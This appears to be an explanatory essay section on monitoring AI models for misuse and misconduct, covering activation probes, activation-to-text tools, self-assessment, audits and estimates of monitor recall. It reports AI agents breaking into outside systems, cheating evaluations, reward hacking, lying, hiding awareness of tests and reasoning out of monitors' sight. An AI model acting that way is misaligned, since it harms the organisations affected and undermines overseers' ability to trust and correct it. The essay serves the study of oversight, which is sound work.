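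Harmful requests are also easier to label than lies. A security expert can judge whether a prompt asks for help with an attack without knowing what happens inside Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues could test their probe on about 7,000 exchanges written by people trying to get forbidden answers. To label a lie, someone has to establish what the model took to be true, and natural examples of lying are scarce.

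A misuse probe can also use the subject of a conversation as a clue, but the subject is little help in detecting lies. When a misuse probe raises an alarm, a second model can usually confirm that a request is dangerous by reading it. A lie can be harder to confirm this way, since the two denials that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied had the same structure whether or not the model was lying.

Misuse is harder to detect in one way, because people who want dangerous help keep looking for new ways to get it. Even so, a monitor's good record against misuse is weak evidence that it would detect misconduct by the model, just as a chip detector that catches spalling may miss a crack that sheds little metal.

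### Probes for misconduct

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal agents in several layers. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the agents' work, further automated investigation, and people who respond to incidents. The aim is to intervene before an incident escalates, which is a more modest goal than predicting the incident.

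The company tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are real but include only those that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks can imitate failures that haven't happened yet, but like saw cuts in a girder, they may not resemble real damage. An audit can uncover incidents that the monitors missed, if the auditors don't rely on the same alarms.

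OpenAI doesn't treat monitoring as sufficient on its own. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which investigators try to bring out bad behaviour, and explains that each has limits.

Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and has built probes that detect it in real time. This is closer to predicting AI failure than detecting misuse is. But the signal accompanies the cheating, as the sound of a breaking wire accompanies structural damage, so detecting it can prompt someone to stop the agent before its next action but does not predict the first instance of cheating.

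Anthropic also uses internal signals to monitor its models in production. Lindsey (2026), whose team builds tools that translate activations into text, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools are becoming the basis of these monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey's main argument for using activation monitors despite their flaws is that the alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Written reasoning has been one of the best sources of evidence about a model's intentions. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve problems without writing out its reasoning won't necessarily plan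 misconduct that way, but its ability to do so makes a clean chain of thought less reassuring. This makes even an imperfect activation monitor more useful, although it doesn't make the monitor more accurate.

Internal signals are also useful after an incident. Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate why a model misbehaved, and such investigations often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time. Investigators at the Carola Bridge similarly examined the fracture surfaces of the wires. The findings can be used to improve later monitors.

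### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a more open-ended tool, which writes a description of whatever a set of activations contains.

The tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations h for one token and writes a short text. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and outputs a list of numbers, ĥ, as an estimate of h. Training rewards both models for making ĥ as close to h as possible.

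Suppose the activations h encode that the user is probably a nurse. If the verbalizer's description omits this, the reconstructor lacks that information, and its output ĥ will be further from h. The verbalizer therefore learns to include it. Nobody has to supply labelled examples of nurses or decide in advance to look for occupation.

Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description could include an invented detail that doesn't harm the reconstruction, or use a familiar word in a way that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly encourages readable or faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training for three Claude models.

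Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, such as varying the prompts. In a separate exercise, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model organism. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and sometimes succeeded even without access to the model's training data.

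The discovery about Opus 4.6 matters for anyone who relies on a track record. If a model behaves well while it internally represents the situation as a test, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will act with real users, and the transcript alone may not reveal the problem. Here an internal signal helped the auditors judge how much weight to give the behavioural tests, rather than predict a failure.

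An auditor using a verbalizer can read a few hundred descriptions and check the surprising ones. A verbalizer monitoring a model in service would produce far more descriptions than people could read, so another model would have to decide which ones should raise an alarm. That model's errors would add to the verbalizer's, and an invented detail that an auditor could dismiss in a minute might set off thousands of false alarms.

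### Asking the model about the conversation

A simpler method has the model assess its own conversations, without reading activations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. After each response, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

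Self-assessment takes little extra compute because Claude has just processed the conversation and the system has stored the results. The system only has to process a short instruction and generate a few tokens of output. Because the stored results are computed from activations, self-assessment and probes are more similar than they seem. Both reuse information the model has already computed about the text, but a probe extracts it with a weighted sum, while self-assessment has the model express it in words.

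On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was a language model with its own instructions, and it also makes mistakes. If it catches 80 of every 100 harmful conversations and all its flags are correct, self-assessment catches 78% of those 80, or about 62. Self-assessment might also catch all, some or none of the 20 that the classifier missed, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 62% to 82%.

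Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that the other methods had not identified, and Anthropic has used its results to improve its other classifiers. Some of the "false positives" behind the 1% figure may therefore have been real misuse that the reference classifier overlooked.

Self-assessment also improves as models do, because the same model holds the conversation and judges it. A probe does not improve automatically, and it needs at least a new threshold after every model update. If Anthropic only wanted to find misuse after the fact, a probe might add little to self-assessment beyond speed. A probe can stop an answer halfway, whereas self-assessment begins when the answer is finished.

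Claude's answers about whether it cheated are less trustworthy than its answers about whether a user wanted something harmful, because Claude may have a reason to hide its own misconduct. Asking may still be useful, since Hollinsworth and colleagues got good results by comparing the probabilities that model organisms gave to admitting and denying a lie. But those probabilities are an internal signal, and the organisms' stated answers were often false. The 78% figure applies only to misuse, so it can't support a claim about the model's own misconduct.

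### What outsiders can check

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that build the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developers intend, was low. It relies partly on track record, inferring from the company's experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if such misalignment did exist.

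Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or training. An engineer might similarly pass a doubtful bridge because it carries only light traffic, but would have to reconsider once heavier trucks arrived. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

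They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's access was also limited. Its review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could assess the company's reasoning but could not test a monitor or count its errors. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers cannot verify either fact.

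monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about the monitors. One claim is that monitors cover every place where the company uses its models internally. Another is that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. A third is that the monitors themselves, which are often built from the developer's own models, deserve trust.

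Incomplete coverage has caused trouble in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models on those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Recall and false alarm rates could not have revealed this, because they cover only the traffic that reaches the monitor.

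Anthropic now plans to give outside evaluators much more access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that evaluators from several organisations will work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and will report incidents. Anthropic also proposes to publish measures of how well it oversees its AI agents. If this happens, outsiders could choose their own sample of sessions, run the monitors on it and check what each alarm turned out to mean, which METR could not do.

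### The missing figures

The most useful test of a misconduct monitor would be its record on misconduct that nobody planted. That record would have to show how many cases the monitor caught, how many it missed, and how many it flagged before the harm was done. No developer seems to have published all three numbers for a monitor that reads activations.

A search of past transcripts at Anthropic suggests how hard it would be to obtain examples of AI failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during security tests by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so people can reasonably disagree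 about how much of this was misconduct.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had left out a set of transcripts from sessions that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

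Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. A probe with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, which Axelsson doubted was attainable, would have raised about 4,800 false alarms on those transcripts and at most four true ones. People could feasibly review 4,800 alarms, so such a probe could be worth having. But four cases are too few to measure its recall precisely. Even if it caught all four, its true recall might be only 50%, since a probe with that recall would catch all four about 6% of the time.

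The number of missed cases is the hardest to estimate, because cases are so rare that a random sample would contain few, if any. One option is to run two different monitors on the same traffic and see how many cases both find. Suppose a probe finds 20 confirmed cases and self-assessment finds 15, including 10 that the probe also found. Self-assessment has found half of the probe's cases, so its recall is probably about one half, and its 15 cases suggest a total of about 30. The two monitors have found 25 different cases between them, which leaves about five that both missed.

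This estimate is too low if the same cases are hard for both monitors to detect, which is likely when both rely on the same model. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate an animal population from repeated trapping and some animals avoid every trap. A third method that works differently, such as investigating user complaints, would help show how large the error is.

Counting advance warnings would be easier, because a developer only has to check whether the first alarm came before the harmful step in each case already found. For the four incidents at Anthropic, that step would be the first unauthorised access to another organisation's system.
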